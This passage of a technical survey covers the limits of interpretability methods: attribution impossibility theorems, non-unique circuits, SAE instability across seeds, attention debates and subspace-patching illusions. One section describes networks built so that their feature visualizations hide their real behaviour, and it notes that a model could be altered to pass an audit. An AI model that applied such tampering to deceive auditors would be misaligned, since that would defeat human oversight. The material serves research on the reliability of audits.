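Here ξ is a random change to the input, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f after that change. The methods differ in which changes they use, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether g must match the model's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add tiny random amounts | Gradients |
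| SmoothGrad | Add larger random amounts | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Add random amounts | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Multiply the whole input by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Multiply the whole input by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Set random groups of features to zero, with different weights on the groups | Outputs |
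| Occlusion | Single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

This explains the two pairs of methods that Krishna and colleagues found. The gradient and SmoothGrad both add noise to the input, while gradient × input and integrated gradients both rescale it. It also explains the disagreement over logistic regression, because on a linear model the methods that add noise to the input return each feature's weight, while those that rescale it return the weight times the feature's value.

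Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve in approximating f. An explanation is a linear model, so its error must be at least d on some input. The explanation therefore does badly in any neighbourhood that contains this input, however accurate it is elsewhere.

The theorem is correct but doesn't establish much about practice, because the troublesome input may be nothing like the case someone wants explained. Han and colleagues' experiment with a network that predicts life expectancy is more informative. They changed the features that each method scored lowest, which should hardly affect the prediction. The methods that rescale inputs or set features to zero did best when these features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead.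 Researchers who compare methods with a removal test may therefore decide the winner when they choose what replaces the removed features.

For data such as incomes, which can take any value in a range, Han and colleagues recommend the methods that add noise. They argue that an explanation of a linear model should recover its weights. This requirement is sensible for someone who wants the weights, but not everyone does. Rosa's two attributions for income are both correct but measure different things. Her gradient of 3 is the rate at which a little more income would raise her score, and her integrated-gradients value of 12 is what her income adds to the score compared with having none.

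### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

How much can someone learn from an attribution about what a model will do if its input changes? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the answer may be nothing at all, even for popular methods. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- *Attribution completeness*. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), the difference between the output at the input x and at the reference x̄. Some methods use the average output over many references instead.
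- *Linearity*. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *A rich enough class of models*. The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones made of several straight segments. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone sees the scores but not the model and has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score or that it would lower it. The test's *sensitivity* is its chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and its *specificity* is its chance of being right when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. A coin flip has 0.5 for both. Always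 choosing the first hypothesis gives 1 and 0. The theorem states that for any test based on a complete and linear attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so no such test can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

An example with one feature shows how this happens. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both functions equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 for both. But the slope at the input is 1 for f and 3 − 4 = −1 for g, so a small rise in x raises f and lowers g. You can't tell from a score of 1 which of these will happen.

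With several features, the proof builds such a pair on purpose. It is easiest to follow for methods that, like integrated gradients and SHAP, also give a score of zero to any feature a model ignores:

1. Take any model f whose output rises when the chosen feature rises slightly, and any model g whose output falls. Call their scores for feature i aᵢ and bᵢ.
2. For each feature i, construct a function uᵢ that depends only on that feature. It equals 0 at the reference, climbs or drops to aᵢ − bᵢ on the way to the input, and is flat around the input.
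3. By completeness, uᵢ has a total score of aᵢ − bᵢ, all of which goes to feature i.
4. Add all of these functions to g. By linearity, the new model's score for feature i is bᵢ + (aᵢ − bᵢ) = aᵢ, the same as for f.
5. Every uᵢ is flat around the input, so the new model's output still falls there.

The two models now have identical scores and opposite behaviour. If a test outputs "rises" with probability p given these scores, it is right with probability p about f and 1 − p about the new model, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Giving the test the model's prediction as well wouldn't help, because adding the right constant to the new model makes its prediction equal to f's without changing the scores.

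The construction requires a gap between the reference and the input where uᵢ can change. It also requires a rich class of models, because a linear function cannot change in one place and stay flat in another.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three common uses of attribution: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features, and telling people, such as rejected loan applicants, what they could change to get a different decision.

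### Limits of the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that misleading pairs of models exist, but not that training often produces them. In many real networks, a positive score may still be evidence that the output will rise, but the score alone can't show whether a given network is one of them.

The theorem also doesn't cover every question. A score of 1 for both f and g correctly measures how much the output changed between the reference and the input. It is a mistake to read that score as a prediction about other inputs.

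The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which shows how each function responds to very small changes. It is less useful for larger changes, such as an extra late payment for Rosa.

Another option is to test the model directly. Raising x from 1 to 1.01 takes f to 1.01 and g to about 0.99, so one more run is enough to distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can work better than complex attribution methods. Questions that cover a wide range of inputs or combinations of features require more runs, but the answers come from the model's actual behaviour.

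In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They start with all the models that would give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree.

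Explanations become informative if people already know that the model is simple enough, for example that it is a shallow tree or that its slope and curvature are small. They can also be informative if the developer guarantees that they hold throughout a region, not just at one point. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, the result assumes that people know little about the model beforehand. Trained networks may be much better behaved than an arbitrary differentiable function, but someone would have to show that.

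Correlated features cause a separate problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Completeness here is a property of the ranking, not of the sum of the scores. The simplest case is a table with two identical columns. One trained model may rely on the first and another on the second, so which column ranks higher is a matter of chance. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and recommend averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. The average is useful for learning which columns matter in general, but an auditor who has to explain one particular model still needs to know which column that model uses.

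### Attribution patching

Mechanistic researchers use attribution formulas too. They often estimate the results of activation patching with a faster method, *attribution patching*:

score = (a* − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is a component's activation in the run to be changed, a* is its activation in the other run, and L is the measured output, such as the difference between two logits. The formula is gradient × input with an activation in place of the input and the other run as the reference. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every component. Grad-CAM had already used gradients at internal activations to explain image classifiers.

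In the lender's network, neurons A and B have activations of 0 and 2 for Karl, and 2 and 0 for Rosa. The score is 3A − 2B, so attribution patching from Rosa's run into Karl's gives (2 − 0) × 3 = 6 for A and (0 − 2) × (−2) = 4 for B. These match the exact patching results because the last step is linear.

The estimate is worse further from the output. Changing Karl's late payments from two to one raises his score by 10 points, but the gradient at his application gives an estimate of only 6, because neuron A is just about to switch on. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from two late payments to one. That average is −10 points per late payment, so the estimate for removing one is the correct 10. Applying the same idea to the connections inside a language model gave the method that did best on average in Mueller and colleagues' circuit benchmark.

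Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about attributions to a model's inputs, so extending it to internal components is an inference. A layer's activations are the inputs to the rest of the network, though, which makes it possible to check each assumption:

| Assumption | Attribution patching with one gradient | Integrated gradients between two sets of activations in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Fails in general | Holds |
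| Linearity | Holds | Holds |
| Rich enough class of models | Holds for most layers, but not close to the output | The same |

Completeness fails for a single gradient because the estimates can be wrong, as with Karl's late payments. With integrated gradients, it holds only within a layer. The scores for Karl's late payments (10), neuron A (6) and neuron B (4) add up to 20 for a change of 10, because the neurons pass on the effect of the late payments. Even within a layer, the scores needn't add up exactly in versions that move only the model's input along the path and read the gradients inside the network.

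The third assumption is weaker for neurons closer to the output because less of the network follows them. After the last neurons, the lender's network only multiplies and adds, so a positive score for raising neuron A means that raising it further would increase the output. For a neuron in an early layer of a language model, the output can rise and fall in almost any way as the neuron's value increases.

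The bigger difference is that researchers usually use patching to find out what would happen if a component took its value from another run. Attribution to inputs shares the advantage of comparing two known points, and researchers can check any estimate by running the exact patch. They can't do this for every component of a large model, but they can use gradients to shortlist components and patch those. Exact patches of one component at a time still miss redundant pathways, and even a circuit that passes every ablation test may not be the only one that does.

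The theorem matters when someone uses the same scores to decide how to steer a model. Suppose a latent's activation is 0 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the output depends on it as in f or g. The latent's score is 1 in both cases, so the score doesn't show whether turning the latent up will produce more of the behaviour. Doubling the activation to 2 raises the output to 2 if the model follows f, but lowers it to −2 if the model follows g. A safety team that wants to suppress a behaviour by steering therefore needs to test the intervention at the strength it plans to use. It also needs to test on varied prompts, because Ghorbani and colleagues' results give reason to expect that gradients will differ between similar inputs.

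Attribution patching avoids the problem that Kindermans and colleagues found. If someone adds a constant m to a layer's activations and adjusts the next layer to cancel it, the score stays the same because it depends on the difference (a* + m) − (a + m), which is still a* − a. The result of a zero ablation can change, even though the model behaves the same, because zero now corresponds to an original activation of −m. Other methods that compare an activation with zero have the same problem.

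## Circuits and features that are not unique

Explanations of a network's internals can conflict too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

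Further research settled that dispute, but a harder problem arises when several explanations pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value. If two unknown numbers add up to 10, for example, neither is identifiable, no matter how precisely anyone measures the sum. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria.

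### Small networks searched exhaustively

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two directions:

- *Where, then what.* Find a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network, then work out what each of its neurons computes.
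- *What, then where.* Start with an algorithm for the task, then look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, swap activations between inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

In the first direction, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had about 536 interpretations on average, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total. In the second direction, the researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm's steps and groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm.

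A simple example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose the inputs are a and b, and later neurons compute XOR from two neurons in the first layer:

| a | b | First neuron (2a + b) | Second neuron (a + 2b) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A researcher has to choose a cutoff to describe each neuron as on or off. With cutoffs of 0.5 for the first neuron and 2.5 for the second, the first computes "a or b" and the second computes "a and b". XOR is then 1 when the first is on and the second is off. With a cutoff of 1.5 for both, the first neuron copies a, the second copies b, and XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Both accounts fit every row, but they describe different algorithms.

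As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, but no network of any size had exactly one interpreted circuit.

The circuit counts exaggerate the number of really different explanations. A circuit qualified if its outputs were right, so adding a connection that didn't change the outputs produced another qualifying circuit. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. The 159 matches are stronger evidence, because they passed tests that used interventions.

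The XOR network is one model with many explanations that all meet the criteria. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns a different problem, in which two models with opposite behaviour share one attribution, so a correct attribution can leave a question about the model unanswered. Running the model on a changed input answers that question, but it does not rule out any explanation that already predicts the outputs. To choose between such explanations, researchers need stricter criteria or, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, more targeted interventions.

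### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, but they can look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits picked the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

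Using only those 11 connections gave the right name over 90% of the time, and using only three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers ruled out those three, they couldn't find a good circuit for the whole task, although they could find one for each of its two sentence patterns separately. So circuits that look almost unrelated can still depend on some of the same parts.

Chen and colleagues think the intact model uses several such circuits at once, but their evidence for this is weak. Their search adjusted roughly 32,000 connections to maximise accuracy, so it may have built a working circuit instead of finding one, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though the model still had about 93% of the second circuit's connections.

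ACDC, the automated method that deletes connections one at a time, also doesn't give a unique result. Chen and colleagues ran it repeatedly, changing only the order in which it tested the attention heads. The circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in every run.

Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying repeated text in five Pythia models, using words of varying frequency. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. But in all except the smallest model, the connections that most frequency groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections that appeared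 for only one group improved performance on the other groups almost as much as on that group.

Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism by training small transformers to follow one rule after one cue and a second rule after another cue. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms, which makes their main result good evidence that different connections don't imply different mechanisms. That result may not apply to tasks with several natural solutions, such as XOR. For practical use, the researchers suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

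The number of alternatives may also depend on the question the model is answering. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Variance in circuit discovery

Even if a model had only one circuit for a task, researchers might find different circuits when they used different samples of data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this with the bootstrap in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They drew 100 datasets at random from the original one, repeating some examples and omitting others, and used gradient estimates to find a circuit for each.

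The overlap between circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was about 0.8 when the researchers generated new datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small by exact patching, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With gradient estimates of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

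The choice of settings could matter even more. When the task was to predict later years, six combinations of settings gave circuits for a version of Llama 3.2 that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. One of the six was the most typical circuit, and its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The circuits for indirect objects also varied widely, but they had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Because these circuits were so poor, their low overlap is weak evidence about whether good circuits are unique.

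Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More data or better estimates might make unstable results stable, but even unlimited data wouldn't make a non-identifiable circuit identifiable. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Stability doesn't establish uniqueness, because a method could choose the same one of several valid circuits every time.

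### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They then matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

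By this standard, two SAEs on Pythia-160M with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them, and two on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Latents without a match tended to have worse explanations, but some had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87, and its closest partner was unrelated. This is a problem for the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, since researchers might use such a list to verify that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

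Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that better design can make SAEs much more consistent. With TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, they reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. Language models also gave similar explanations for similar latents, so cosine similarity partly reflects meaning.

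An average of 0.80 doesn't mean the SAEs shared 80% of their latents. If half the pairs matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold. Song and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the most consistent results. They used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose did on the same model, and smaller SAEs tend to overlap more. The two studies also disagree about design, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than an older type.

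Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that TopK SAEs can recover a unique set of features under ideal conditions. They tested this on artificial data in which they knew the true features:

| True features | Latents in the SAE | Similarity to the true features | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, several could represent the same feature, and which ones the SAE learned varied with the random seed. An SAE with too few latents couldn't represent every feature. In a simpler test with as many latents as features, TopK SAEs reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't choose the matching number of latents.

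Consistency is also lowest for rarely active latents, where safety researchers may need it most. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents but 0.51 for the rarest.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents aren't simply noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Different runs can describe that region with different sets of latents.

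Removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. This is only slightly reassuring for safety, because removing a latent for a rare dangerous behaviour would also have little effect on average.

Consistency also depends on how many latents can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with a limit of 64 active latents, 56% with a limit of 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single SAE predicted fairly well which latents would be stable, which could spare researchers from training many SAEs.

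### Whether uniqueness matters

Having several valid explanations of a model may do no harm. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who want to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions.

This is a good reply when researchers can test the result directly. If turning down a latent reliably reduces a harmful behaviour without side effects, it doesn't matter that another SAE would have produced a different latent. But it is a poor reply when researchers want to show that something is absent. A team that finds no latent for deception in one SAE can't conclude that the model has no such feature, because an SAE trained with another seed might have revealed it. A team that disables one circuit for a dangerous behaviour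 needs to check that no other circuit can produce it.

Song and colleagues accept that latents from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want safety claims to rest on measured consistency. Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds among the challenges and failure modes of SAEs. Consistency across seeds wouldn't prove that a list of features is complete, since every SAE might miss the same rare feature.

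### Disclosing identification assumptions

A high faithfulness score validates a circuit but doesn't identify it, because another circuit may score just as well. Lin and Liu argue that researchers who make causal claims should state what else has to be true for their evidence to support one explanation over the others. They ask for five things:

1. The abstract states whether the paper claims causation or only association.
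2. A causal claim comes with the strategy that is meant to identify the cause, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what would follow if the main assumptions failed.

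They borrowed this practice from economics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. For SAEs, one such assumption is that the latents match the model's own features instead of being one of many possible ways to divide up the activations.

Lin and Liu then audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, including those by Wang and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues:

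| What the paper contains | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of its identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A clear distinction between validation and identification | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two papers that made the distinction clearly were both critiques of existing methods.

Ten papers can show that the omission occurs in well-known work, but not how common it is. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Even if the sample had been random, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with about one in four papers having one. The coding also seems harsh in places. For example, Wang and colleagues get a "no" for testing assumptions, although they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it wasn't.

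An extension to 30 papers is weak evidence for its size. It found no section on assumptions in any of them, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would hardly ever appear. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

As Lin and Liu note, the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. In their worked example, Wang and colleagues would have had to list the assumption that their circuit contains every pathway for identifying indirect objects. Readers would then know which claim was in question when Chen and colleagues reported circuits for the same task that shared almost no connections.

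## Persuasive examples and the charge of rediscovery

Readers rarely see the alternatives to a published explanation. They usually see a few examples, such as a heat map over a sentence or the texts that activate a neuron most, and judge whether they make sense. In four disputes between 2019 and 2024, researchers argued over examples that made sense but may have proved much less than they seemed to.

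### Attention weights

Attention heat maps became popular in language research partly because the weights come from the model itself. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe Jain and Wallace's experiments and reply to them in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019).

The disputed models were recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then used attention weights to combine the activations from every position. Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the effect of leaving it out. Those two measures agreed well with each other, but attention didn't agree strongly with either. Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would give nearly the same prediction, first by shuffling the weights and then by searching for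 the most different ones. Such weights were easy to find on most of the datasets.

For example, suppose a model's score is the weighted sum of three words' contributions, which are 3, 2 and 1. Weights of (½, 0, ½) and (0, 1, 0) both give a score of 2, but their heat maps highlight entirely different words. The film reviews in one dataset averaged 179 words, which allows far more alternatives. Jain and Wallace concluded that if such different maps fit the same prediction, none of them can be relied on as its faithful explanation.

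Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first experiment convincing but not the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights after training, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- *Equal weights.* They fixed all the weights at the same value. On two news datasets this hardly affected performance, so changing the attention there proves little either way. They dropped both datasets.
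- *Random seeds.* They retrained the model from eight starting points. For some medical records, the heat maps already varied a lot, which makes a very different map less surprising.
- *A second model.* They trained a new model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention.
- *A simpler network.* They gave the attention weights to a network that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it did.

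The second model was trained to minimise

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models that performed about as well as the original with substantially different heat maps. This partly supports Jain and Wallace, although the differences were less extreme than theirs.

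The table gives the simpler network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model, with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

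The original weights pick out words that help another network, so they clearly aren't arbitrary. But this doesn't prove that they describe how the original model used those words. For the diabetes records, the comparison with the second model is also a little unfair, because the version in the table had a larger λ and was already less accurate than the original.

Jain and Wallace's argument also has a weakness, because it relies on two models with the same predictions having to reason in the same way. This is the first of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified a year later. The second model may attend to different words because it works differently, in which case its heat map is not evidence against the original's.

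Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides an explanation, but not the only one. That is enough for someone who wants a plausible account, but they agreed that researchers looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" should be cautious.

Other researchers later tested attention by removing words. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that multiplying attention by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova raised a more basic question, which was why attention needed to be faithful when saliency methods already existed. Researchers have continued to use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025)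 cites both sides, presents attention weights as a partial explanation, and checks them by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

### Sentences that activate a neuron

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what neurons represent by examining the sentences that activate them most in four collections of text. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences about historical events that began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection would have found a neat but incomplete explanation of the neuron.

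The researchers then had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without telling them how the set had been chosen. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets for neurons but only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, which nobody had any reason to think were meaningful. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

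Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes of the illusion. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The first two can make the same direction in that space seem to mean different things in different collections. Similarly, someone who looked only at the northernmost towns in a country might think "north" meant mountains in Italy and heat in Australia.

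Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection of sentences, but for only 1.9% in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The study used one activation vector per sentence from one model, so its figures may not apply to other models or to SAE latents. Its advice to test an explanation on several datasets still applies to both. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a latent for refusing requests, identified from chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

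### Images made to activate a neuron

Feature visualization avoids depending on a dataset by creating an image that strongly activates a neuron, but that image may be unlike the network's normal inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) exploited this difference to build networks whose visualizations had nothing to do with their normal behaviour.

They started with a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that appear during visualization. Three more neurons combine these signals, with k a large constant:

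B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero and A equals F, which responds to feathers. During visualization, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D, which responds to doughnuts. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Adding this circuit to every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A slightly different circuit could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Another method made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a second network nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

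This matters for safety because other researchers had proposed using feature visualization to audit models, and a company that wanted to hide something could alter its model before the audit. Geirhos and colleagues think this scenario may rarely be realistic, so they also tested a network that nobody had tampered with.

If a visualization of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Compared with photographs of their own class, visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

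Low similarity in the earliest layers is unsurprising, since visualizations have odd colours and textures. That explanation is weaker for the middle layers, where neurons are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The test covers only visualizations of last-layer neurons, though, because those are the neurons whose correct meaning is known.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what even a perfect visualization could reveal. Two neurons can have the same most and least activating images, with the same activation values for those images, and still respond in opposite ways to a third image, one close to its maximum and the other close to its minimum. Without further knowledge of a neuron, no method of predicting its response can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this is a worst-case result,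 and it doesn't show that real neurons behave this way. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### Patching a single direction

Interventions can also mislead, although they seem less vulnerable to misleading examples because they change the model's behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for *subspace patching*, which copies only part of a component's activation from one run to another, often its value along a single direction.

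They illustrate the problem with a network that simply outputs its input x. It has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output. If we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output of the x = 5 run, although the patch leaves the third neuron unchanged. The patch uses the information in h₁ to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

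Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained a direction to carry this information in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant for the task. The layer maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so many directions in its activations have no effect on later layers. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, which later attention heads take as direct input.

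They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the preference disappears, and above that the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
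| The trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the block depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Patching the whole block should transfer all the information it contains about the names, but this didn't help at all. The researchers could also find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They found a similar pattern for facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why an earlier method could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

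In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that found the directions. They argued that the results simply reflected how networks spread information over many neurons, and that the test for illusions could reject good explanations.

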